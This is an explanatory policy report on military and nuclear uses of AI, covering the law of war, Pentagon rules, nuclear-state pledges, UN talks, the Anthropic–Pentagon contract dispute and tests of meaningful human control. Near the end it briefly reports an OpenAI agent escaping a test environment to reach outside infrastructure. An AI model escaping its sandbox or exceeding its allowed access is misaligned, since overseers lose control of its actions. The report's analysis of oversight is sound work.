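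Drones may give leaders a way to avoid escalation, because an enemy can destroy one without killing anyone. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it might have killed 150 people and would have been disproportionate. He might have found it much harder to hold back if a pilot had died. India and Pakistan also used many drones against each other in May 2025, and their conflict ended after four days without the use of nuclear weapons.

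These cases show that leaders can treat the loss of a drone as minor. But that may also tempt them to take more risks, such as sending a drone over a missile base where they would not send a pilot. Unmanned attacks can also kill people, as drones did in the conflict between India and Pakistan.

A RAND study for the US Air Force supports a broader version of the opposing case. It found that individual technologies usually contribute to failures of deterrence rather than cause them, and that small improvements in capability are rarely decisive. On this view, AI is unlikely to start a nuclear war between countries that have no other reason to fight. However, the study also found that the risk is greatest when several technologies together worsen older causes of war, and that this might happen over the next two decades.

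Horowitz expects the danger to depend largely on how secure each country feels. A state confident that some of its weapons would survive an attack can wait, and has little reason to rely on unproven software. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted to automate because their arsenals are more vulnerable. If so, better AI surveillance by a stronger country could push a weaker one towards automation, even if the stronger country kept AI out of its own nuclear decisions.

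## What rules apply, and who enforces them?

No treaty deals specifically with AI in war, and the two best-known sets of binding AI rules don't cover it either. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence. The law of war still applies, because it governs attacks regardless of the technology used. Some further limits come from national laws and policies, governments' promises, and the terms on which companies sell their models.

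### The law of war

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but its basic targeting rules bind them as customary law.

Suppose a decision-support system identifies a large house as a militia headquarters, with a score of 85%, and a commander is considering a strike.

The rule of **distinction** allows attacks only on military targets. Under the protocol, a commander who is in doubt about a normally civilian building, such as a house or a school, must presume it is civilian. The protocol doesn't define doubt as a percentage, so a score of 85% does not settle whether there is doubt.

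**Precautions** include doing "everything feasible" to verify the target. What is feasible depends on the time and equipment available. If the militia shows no sign of leaving and a recent photograph takes five minutes to check, the commander should check it. AI could therefore make the law more demanding in practice, because a commander whose software can compare old and new images in seconds would find it hard to argue that there was no time.

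**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software might estimate that six civilians are in a house used by a militia. Whether six deaths would be excessive depends on what the strike would achieve, for instance whether the militia is directing an attack from the house or only storing radios there. That is a value judgement, which the commander still has to make however accurate the estimate is.

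Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that the law lets people rely on automated tools to inform and carry out these judgements, within limits. People must still be able to reasonably foresee and control a weapon's effects, though states dispute the exact terms. The main legal worry about decision support is that commanders might adopt the machine's assessment instead of making their own.

Under the law, commanders are judged on what they knew or could reasonably have found out at the time. A commander who makes every feasible check and relies on a normally accurate system may kill civilians by mistake without breaking the law. A commander who knew that the software often failed in snow and used it unchecked in a snowstorm would have a much weaker defence.

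States that have joined the protocol must also review new weapons before using them. Article 36 requires them to determine whether international law would forbid a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The United States carries out similar reviews under its own policy. Machine learning makes these reviews harder because an update can change how a weapon behaves after its review, and Article 36 doesn't specify how large a change requires another review. It is also unclear whether a program that only recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare.

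### Who punishes a breach?

Armed forces mostly check their own compliance. Military lawyers advise on targets, commanders order investigations, and military courts can try soldiers. States don't have to publish their weapons reviews or the data behind a strike, so outsiders often rely on wreckage, satellite images and leaks.

Mistaken attacks rarely lead to criminal trials. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, and the general in charge said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The UN mission that investigated the Minab school strike treated recklessness as enough for a war crime, but it cannot prosecute anyone.

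AI could make it harder to prove a crime. An analyst might say the system made the recommendation, the commander might say the analyst had checked it, and the developer might say the military supplied the data. Commanders can be criminally responsible for failing to stop crimes by their subordinates, but software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. Even if no individual is guilty, the state remains responsible for an unlawful attack and may owe compensation, but victims usually have no court that can make it pay.

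The International Criminal Court can try individuals, but its jurisdiction depends on where the attack took place and the nationality of the accused. Ukraine is a member, so the court could investigate the Russian drone strike that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. It could investigate an American strike in Iran only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred the case. The court has no police, so it relies on governments to arrest suspects.

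### What does Directive 3000.09 require?

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States said the word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level varies with the weapon, the setting and the task. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open sea may need less human judgment than a drone searching a town.

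The directive is more specific about design and testing. A weapon must work as intended in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. Operators need training and controls they can understand.

Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the military fields the weapon, the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition must agree. The deputy defense secretary can waive these approvals in cases of urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

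Some weapons don't need the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot and Aegis broadly fit that last description, and crews of such systems have shot down friendly aircraft. But the exemption is defensible for anti-missile weapons because they may have only seconds to react, and they still need testing and legal review.

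The update that the White House ordered was due in early September 2026, but still does not appear to be public.

Outsiders can do little to enforce the directive, because it is an internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. An officer who ignored it might face discipline, but a civilian harmed by a weapon that had skipped the review could not sue under it. Congress has gradually required the Pentagon to disclose more. The Pentagon must notify Congress of waivers and changes to the directive, and must report periodically until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These requirements let members of Congress ask questions and cut funding, but they do not forbid any weapon.

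### Why decision support falls outside the directive

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not programs like Maven, which only pass recommendations to a person. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this gap rests on a mistaken assumption that such programs leave human judgement intact. In their view, the program has already shaped the decision by the time a person sees the options.

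As a result, a drone that chooses among trucks on one road would normally need two rounds of approval by senior officials, while the directive requires no such approval for software that proposes 1,000 targets a day, even though that software could put far more people at risk. Decision-support programs must still go through ordinary procurement and testing, and every strike they contribute to must comply with the law of war.

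Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending the directive to these programs. They want the Pentagon to name one person in the chain of command who is accountable for each attack based on an AI-generated target. People would have to review each of these targets carefully at every stage, and lawyers would have to review the software as a means or method of warfare.

A rule that named one officer as accountable would address the problem of people blaming one another. But it could make that officer a scapegoat if they had only two minutes per target and no access to the underlying data. The rule would be fair only if the officer had the power to delay a strike.

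Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act set up a Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, including those that contribute to decisions about force. This could become a common test for decision-support software, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more testing in the meantime.

States could also address decision support internationally. Blanchard and Bruun set out three options: add it to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start separate talks, or leave it to general efforts on military AI. The first option would use diplomats' experience with questions of human control, but could overload talks that have already lasted more than a decade.

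### What has Congress said about nuclear weapons?

Section 1638 of the 2025 defence act makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The three safeguards listed are the functioning of the weapons, the checks that an order is genuine, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions".

The third safeguard would rule out a system that launched missiles by itself, but it does much less to control the information a president receives. Suppose an AI program wrongly reports an attack, the president believes it, and crews follow a genuine order to launch. People would have taken every action the safeguard requires of them, so the launch would comply with it.

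Congress can check compliance better than most outsiders because it has access to classified briefings and can ask its audit office to investigate. But section 1638 is a statement of policy and sets no penalty. A bill introduced in 2023 by Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others would have banned federal spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. This would have been stronger because federal officials can face penalties for violating a spending ban, but the bill did not become law.

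### What have the nuclear states promised?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in public documents that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The wording varies a lot.

| State | Document | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human stays "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
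| Britain | Ministry of Defence AI policy, 2022 | Human political control of nuclear weapons continues at all times, whatever use is made of AI |
| France | Joint paper with Britain and the United States, 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| China | Accounts of the Biden–Xi meeting, November 2024 | Humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
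| Russia | Nuclear doctrine, 2024 | The president takes the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| India | Nuclear doctrine, 2003 | Only the civilian political leadership can authorise nuclear retaliation |
| Pakistan | National Command Authority Act, 2010 | A body chaired by the prime minister commands the nuclear forces |

The Russian, Indian and Pakistani documents state who is in charge but don't mention AI, so they are weaker evidence of a promise about AI than the other four. A launch decided by a machine alone would still contradict them.

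The American and French wording is the broadest because it covers "informing" a decision as well as making it. On a strict reading, a fully automated warning system would break that promise even if the president personally ordered the launch. The 2024 American–Chinese statement covers only the decision, so it would permit such a system.

Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law gives the country's leader sole command, but also requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not mention AI, and officers might carry out the strike under standing orders, but the requirement still runs counter to a promise of human control.

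No inspectors check these promises, and no state has agreed to a penalty for breaking them. Checking would be very difficult because a state would have to show rivals the software in its most secret systems. The promises may still be useful, since they give officials a reason to object to an automated launch system. But leaders want to keep control of launch decisions anyway, so the promises are easy to make and are weak evidence that any state has given up something it wanted.

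### From Lima in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. It was the first time the two leaders had publicly taken this position together, but they did not define human control or agree on how to verify it.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, 2026).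 No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

If Bessent is right, the 2026 agreement covers far more than the one from 2024, because it applies to conventional weapons too. But "involved" is weaker than "control", since even a person who spends 20 seconds approving a target is involved in the decision. Without a written text, neither government can easily hold the other to the agreement, and later officials may remember it differently.

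A plan from earlier in the year may be more practical. Axios reported that after a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. If a Chinese drone malfunctioned near an American ship, for example, Chinese officials could use the channel to explain the malfunction before the United States responded.

In November 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, voted against it. The vote shows that many states without nuclear weapons want to discuss the subject at the UN. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so the resolution would not require any state to change its systems.

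### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

States meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to hold further talks to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years, but left open whether those rules would be legally binding. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and negotiators argued over a few words until after four in the morning.

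Governments and campaigners described the outcome of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons very differently. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a mandate to begin drafting an instrument and a significant step forward (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both descriptions are fair, because drafting is more than the states had previously agreed to do, but the document they draft could turn out to be voluntary.

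One member can block an agreement even if the other 127 support it, so the level of support matters less than it would in a majority vote. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. In the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, a resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 166 votes to three in December 2024, and another passed by 164 to six a year later. The United States voted for the first and against the second.

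Some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should be ready to start a separate process. Governments frustrated with the consensus rule have done this before, negotiating bans on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 outside the convention. Most countries joined the landmine ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and in 2025 five European countries near Russia decided to leave it.

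A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably set stronger formal rules, and might make these weapons less acceptable even to countries that stayed out. But it would not bind the main producers. Compliance would also be harder to check than with a landmine ban, because inspectors can count landmines, while the difference between an autonomous drone and one that needs human approval may be a software setting.

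### Voluntary declarations

Voluntary declarations are easier to agree on because they create no legal duties. The United States launched a political declaration on military AI in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It asks them to review the legality of their systems, test them, be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways, and train the people who use them. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it applies to military AI in general, including decision support.

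A separate series of summits, called REAIM, began in the Netherlands in 2023. The 2024 summit in Seoul produced a document that included a passage on human control of nuclear weapons. About 60 countries endorsed it, but China did not. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed that summit's document, and the United States and China did not sign.

The smaller number shows that voluntary rules do not necessarily attract more countries over time. It does not prove that governments care less about the risks, since the documents and political circumstances differed. Nobody checks whether signatories follow the rules, and a state that ignores them risks only criticism.

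### The Anthropic dispute

AI companies can also set limits through their contracts. The American company Anthropic allowed its Claude models to be used for national security, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Neither restriction covered decision support itself, so the military could use Claude in Maven.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require that suppliers allow any lawful use of their AI. Anthropic refused in February. In March Hegseth declared the use of Claude in Pentagon systems a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the court's opinion, lists the Pentagon's three main concerns: the refusal itself, Anthropic's ability to change the model's safeguards, and questions from one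 of its executives about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. The Pentagon said these questions raised concerns that the company might disable its software.

Anthropic suggested that the last concern was a misunderstanding. It also said it had no back door or remote "kill switch" in Claude.

On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Relying on a 2018 law about risks in government purchasing, the majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product even with good intentions, because the law's definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The absence of a kill switch did not help Anthropic's case, because the Pentagon would need new versions, which the company shapes through training.

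Judge Henderson disagreed. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she read it as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, and an open contract restriction is neither. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

A federal court in California had reached a different result on 27 August, when it set aside a parallel designation under another law. It found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). The two rulings are partly compatible, because the California case involved a narrower definition of supply chain risk, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under that definition. They conflict mainly over the government's motive.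 The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's public support for AI regulation is protected speech, but concluded that the Pentagon had acted because the company rejected a contract term.

In October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are few to base a prediction on.

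The Pentagon has reasonable grounds to want control over its tools. Voters can hold a government, but not a company, responsible for military policy, and commanders need to know that a program will work during an operation. But the department could have met much of that need by buying from another supplier. The designation goes further by also keeping Claude out of the systems that contractors run for the department.

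Anthropic's limits would also have been hard to enforce. A company may not be able to see how the military uses its model on classified networks. According to media reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, so it apparently depended partly on a contractor for information. Anthropic could train a model to refuse some tasks, but in the Vals AI tests, models rarely refused targeting tasks. It could also end the contract, which would stop future use of its own models, but the military could still use a competitor's models for the same tasks.

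If suppliers must allow every lawful use, only the law and the Pentagon's own policies limit autonomous weapons. The Pentagon can revise one of those policies, Directive 3000.09, by itself, whereas changing a contract that bans such weapons requires both sides to agree.

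## What would make human control real?

A person who must approve an attack has little control over it if they have no time to examine it, no information except the machine's own, or no authority to refuse. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that oversight can fail even with people involved, because they must act too fast, cannot see the underlying data, or work for an institution that rewards speed over checking.

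People who approve a decision without a real choice may also feel less responsible for it. In a drone-supervision experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the drone's crash. This finding doesn't show whether they could prevent fewer crashes, but an officer who feels unable to affect the outcome has less reason to check carefully.

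### Five conditions an army could test

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on a theory that an overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own behaviour (which exhaustion can weaken) and the motivation to do the job properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that the intervention must be possible in the circumstances. For example, a stop button is useless once jamming has cut the link to the drone.

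Motivation is hard to measure, but an army could test five more practical conditions.

| Condition | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Time to review | Compare how long reviewers spend on each target with how long a proper check takes |
| Evidence independent of the machine | Trace each piece of evidence to its source, and count those that bypass the software and its database |
| Knowledge of the machine's limits | Ask reviewers to predict which examples the software will get wrong |
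| Power to say no | Count refusals, and find out what happened to the attack and to the officer who refused |
| Records for later review | Ask an outsider to reconstruct who approved a strike and what they saw |

The conditions work only together. An officer with an hour to review the strike on the Minab school could still have approved it if the only evidence came from the outdated database.

An army could test reviewers by hiding known errors in an exercise. If it added 50 wrong targets to a list and the reviewers rejected 40 of them, their catch rate would be 80%, although with only 50 examples the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. The army would also need to count the correct targets the reviewers rejected.

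### Testing the people along with the software

Software that performs well in a laboratory may do badly when a tired crew uses it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* therefore proposes testing nuclear AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, while "red teams" simulate attacks on the software. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a summary of a discussion among more than 60 specialists, also recommends evaluating people and software as a team, partly because AI models can be very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others.

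Such tests could also show which screen design works best. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared showing people the AI's advice before or after they made their own judgement. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were quicker but more often relied on it too much. Overall accuracy was similar. Showing the advice afterwards may still be the better choice where wrongly accepting the AI's advice is the most dangerous mistake. The participants were online volunteers, though, not targeting staff.

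The Pentagon's rules for buying software do not guarantee a test of human oversight. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) traces a hypothetical targeting program through those rules. It finds that broader policies on responsible AI apply, but that the rules include no fixed check before the execution phase to confirm that people will be technically able to oversee the program.

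Realistic tests are expensive because they need troops, equipment and classified data, and engineers must repeat them after significant updates. The results help only if someone acts on them. Before the 2003 shootdowns, the Army did not train Patriot crews to handle problems that tests had revealed.

### Limits set before launch

People can control a weapon while it operates or beforehand, by setting limits. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) explains that someone deciding in real time can use the latest information, while someone deciding in advance has more time to think about the moral questions. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives" so that people keep moral and legal responsibility for autonomous weapons.

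The limits could cover the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. A 2024 UN report listed the ability to set such limits among the requirements for human control, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025).

Limiting the area where a drone operates can prevent many errors without any improvement in the software. In the earlier example, 40 of the 1,000 vehicles on a road were army trucks, and the software flagged 36 of them along with 48 civilian vehicles. Suppose the crew sends the drone to a military track used by the same 40 trucks and only ten civilian vehicles. With the same error rates, the software would flag 36 trucks and, on average, half a civilian vehicle. The civilian share of flagged vehicles would fall from 57% to about 1.4%.

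But the drone has to know where it is. In the earlier calculation, a small sensor error can put a drone 1.8 kilometres off course after ten minutes without satellite navigation, which could easily take it from the military track to the public road. A safe design would therefore stop the drone from attacking when it could not confirm its position.

These limits also prevent attacks on some real targets, such as an army truck just outside the area, and an enemy who worked out the boundaries could stay outside them. Naval guns that fire automatically at missiles over open sea have a good record, which is consistent with such limits helping, but neither army in Ukraine has published a comparison of drones with and without them.

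### Dates on target data

A target record could show the date of the latest picture, the date an analyst last judged what the building was for, and the evidence the analyst used. The software could then block a strike if either date was too old. This would address the kind of error behind the Minab strike, in which a building was still labeled as military years after its military use had ended.

Such checks take little time for fixed targets. If each one takes five minutes, ten analysts could compare old and new pictures of 1,000 targets in about one working day, and they could do this before a war begins.

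The dates must record actual checks. If the software updated the date whenever a new satellite picture arrived, the old military label could look current even though nobody had examined the picture, which might show a playground. An analyst who did examine it might still repeat the mistake. Central Command has tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets since Minab, but it has not published figures on how many errors the new rules catch.

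### Keeping one warning channel free of AI

In a nuclear warning centre, officers could receive satellite and radar data through at least one channel that uses only older, fixed-rule software. AI could alert them to something unusual, but its assessment would not count as one of the two independent detections they need to confirm an attack. This would protect against a single AI program making the satellite and radar data appear to match.

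The question is becoming more pressing. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, including the interpretation of "vast data streams", according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). This goes further than the command's earlier statements of what it hoped to do, but it does not establish that AI interprets missile warnings.

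The 1979 and 1980 false alarms are the best evidence for keeping a warning channel separate from the AI, because officers recognised both errors by checking the sensors directly. The military would have to maintain both channels and keep crews skilled in using the older one. The older channel might also miss a real missile that the AI had found, and officers would need a rule for what to do when the two disagreed.

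A separate channel also needs barriers that stop AI tools from reaching data or functions outside their assigned role. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) supports such "firebreaks" and cites a recent breach in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. The incident shows that a developer's assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, although it does not show that a model could break into a nuclear command system.

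### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review checks whether a nuclear system would remain safe if part of it failed. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) traces the idea to 1958, when the US Air Force arranged for bombers to turn back unless they received a specific order to continue, so that a radio failure would stop the attack. The same rule would make many drones in Ukraine useless, since they need to finish their attacks when jamming cuts their link to the operator. But it suits nuclear weapons, because an accidental nuclear attack could be far worse than a failed one.

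The United States is the only country known to have carried out comprehensive reviews of the safeguards on its nuclear weapons. After the first, in 1990–92, the Navy added coded locks to its submarine-launched Trident missiles. Congress ordered the second in 2022. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, Congress wanted it to cover mistaken use of nuclear weapons after a false warning as well as unauthorised use.

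The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* says the second review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing, whereas Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that it had not. The Initiative helped get the review into law, so it is probably better informed.

The Trident locks show that a review can lead to a concrete safeguard, but they protect against unauthorised launches, not false warnings. There is no public evidence of what the second review changed. AI also makes such reviews harder. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that reviewers may no longer be able to assume that systems behave largely as designed or can be tested adequately.

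The main obstacle is secrecy, since reviewers need access to classified systems and the public can't check whether anyone followed the reviewers' advice. But some openness is possible. Berghofer notes that France's defence code publicly describes how the country separates the people who keep its nuclear weapons secure from those who carry out launch orders.

### Judging risk by nuclear function

Officials could assess each use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) separately, rather than accept or reject it throughout the system. Specialists convened by the Federation of American Scientists listed eight areas of use: research, monitoring, decision-making, planning, communications, maintenance, force management and force direction. They considered research one of the less risky uses but thought decision support could pose an extreme risk.

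The Federation warns that a tool can gradually take on a more dangerous function. Suppose engineers install a program to predict when a radar needs repair, and officers later start ignoring warnings from any radar the program flags as faulty. The software hasn't changed, but it now affects whether officers treat an attack as real. One of the Federation's policy options is therefore to require new review, testing and approval before anyone uses a tool for a riskier function.

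Saltini and Pan, who proposed a numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch, borrowed the approach from civil nuclear power. In 1986 the American regulator set a goal of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that such calculations capture human and organisational failures poorly, which is why the regulator also kept its requirement for several layers of protection. This weakness matters a great deal in nuclear warning, where the layers include officers who may be tired and leaders who may be frightened.

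Shanahan adds that no current simulation can reproduce the whole command system in a real crisis. A risk assessment could still identify a dangerous connection between two systems, even if its final numerical estimate was unreliable. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, a joint project with two American organisations, calls existing recommendations "tentative and scattershot" and plans to assess specific safeguards through tabletop exercises and other feedback.

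### Reporting near misses

An incident-reporting system records errors that people caught as well as those that caused harm. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 wrong targets, investigators can study those 80 near misses as well as the 20 mistaken approvals. Engineers might then find, for example, that most of the errors involved snow or old photographs.

Reports of mistakes have to reach someone who can fix the problem, unlike the analyst's note about the Minab school, which sat outside the main intelligence database. Officers also need to know that reporting a mistake will not end their careers. But reporting takes staff time, and a leaked report could show an enemy how to fool the software.

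The Federation also suggests channels for the government and AI developers to share incident reports. Developers could then fix a fault for every user, but they might need access to classified information to understand it.

### More time for a nuclear decision

Slower launch plans could give a president more time to decide than any improvement in software. One option is a policy of not launching until nuclear explosions have confirmed an attack. Another is de-alerting, which makes missiles physically slower to launch, for example by storing their warheads separately.

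Both options reduce the danger of a false warning, whether the error comes from AI, a faulty chip or a person. The 1983 Soviet false alarm is some evidence for this, since Soviet plans at the time did not call for a launch on a satellite warning alone.

The main drawback of de-alerting is that an attack could destroy land-based missiles before they launched. A country with submarines at sea can accept that risk more easily than one whose weapons are all vulnerable. In a crisis, both sides might also rush to make their missiles ready again, and each could mistake the other's preparations for an attack.

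In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) urges nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. But Su and colleagues find that states with launch-on-warning postures seem to be holding to them more firmly.

### One strike, one list and one warning

The table applies the conditions to three cases: a drone sent after a supply truck, a list of 1,000 targets, and a warning of an intercontinental missile attack.

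| | Drone strike | Target list | Missile warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time** | Perhaps minutes before the drone locks on, seconds afterwards | Days for buildings, minutes for mobile launchers | As little as three minutes for the president |
| **Independent evidence** | Video from a second drone | A recent picture and public maps | A second type of sensor, shown without AI processing |
| **Known limits** | Snow, decoys, civilian vehicles that look military | Old labels and records that share a source | Sensor faults and unfamiliar kinds of launch |
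| **Power to refuse** | The pilot can turn away while the link works | An officer can hold one target without stopping the rest | The president can wait if enough weapons would survive |
| **Set beforehand** | Area, time limit and target types | Maximum age of data and number of targets | Launch posture and rules for confirming an attack |

Approval of a drone strike can be meaningful if a pilot looks at the truck before marking it. If the drone searches for a truck by itself, the crew controls the attack almost entirely through the limits it sets before launch. A drone that transmits nothing leaves little record of its attack. The unit could send a second drone to film the strike, but that costs money and might not work under jamming.

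Commanders can make approval of the target list feasible by matching the number of targets to what reviewers have time to check. Ten reviewers who spend ten minutes on each target can check 480 in an eight-hour shift. If the software proposes 1,000, the commander can add reviewers or postpone 520 targets. Approving all 1,000 that day without more reviewers would make the review of many targets a formality.

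During a missile warning, officers may have time to compare sensors, but a president with three minutes to decide cannot investigate how an AI program reached its conclusion. The European Leadership Network says leaders should at least know which assessments come from AI, be able to challenge them, and have the time and authority to disregard them. In the fastest attacks, a leader would have that time only if the country had already decided not to rely on launch on warning.

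### The military case against delay

Delay can lead to deaths. While officers check whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher, it may fire at a town or drive away. An army that reviews every target for ten minutes could also lose a battle to one that doesn't. A safeguard can effectively disable a weapon, as happened in 2003 when a rule kept Patriot crews from firing without special permission.

A simple calculation shows when a check is worth the delay. Suppose a share *q* of proposed targets is wrong, and a check catches a share *c* of those errors. Let *e* be the chance that a real target escapes during the check. *W* is the harm from attacking a wrong target, and *L* is the harm that an escaped target goes on to cause. Leaving aside correct targets that reviewers wrongly reject, the check prevents more harm than it causes if:

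*q* × *c* × *W* > (1 − *q*) × *e* × *L*

If 10% of targets are wrong and the check catches 80% of them, the left side is 0.08*W*. A building cannot move, so *e* is close to zero and the check is almost always worthwhile. But if a launcher has a 50% chance of escaping during a ten-minute check, the right side is 0.45*L*, and the check is worthwhile only if a mistaken strike would do more than 5.6 times as much harm as an escaped launcher. A one-minute check that catches half the errors and lets 5% of launchers escape would be worthwhile if a mistaken strike would do more than 0.9 times as much harm as an escaped launcher.

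The military objection is therefore strongest for mobile targets and incoming missiles, and weakest for buildings that have been on target lists for years. Armies can save time for urgent cases by checking fixed targets early and setting rules for defensive weapons in advance. Mistakes also harm the army that makes them, since a missile that hits a school can't be used against a launcher, and a misidentified aircraft may be friendly.

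Delay can be useful in a nuclear crisis. A specialist at the Federation's discussion pointed out that slow human channels, such as diplomacy, give governments time for restraint. That argument is less persuasive for a country that expects to lose all its nuclear weapons in the first attack.

### What rivals can check without seeing the software

Suppose the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of launch decisions, and Chinese inspectors examined an American command computer. American operators could load a different program the next day. Even if they didn't, the inspectors couldn't tell from a trained model's internal numbers how it would behave in every situation. Full access would also help China find ways to deceive the American system, so Washington would have good reason to refuse it.

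Saltini and Pan prefer shared safety goals to bans on particular technologies, partly because bans on software are hard to verify. But a safety goal, such as a one-in-ten-million risk of accidental launch, would also be hard for a rival to verify.

States can avoid the problem by agreeing on behaviour they can observe. Su and colleagues suggest building on the American–Soviet agreements of 1972 on incidents at sea and 1989 on dangerous military activities. For example, two countries could agree to keep uncrewed aircraft at least 50 kilometres from each other's early-warning radars. The radar's owner could see whether a drone had come too close without knowing whether a person or a program was flying it. The rule would not prevent a malfunction, but it would give the radar's owner more time to ask the other country about one.

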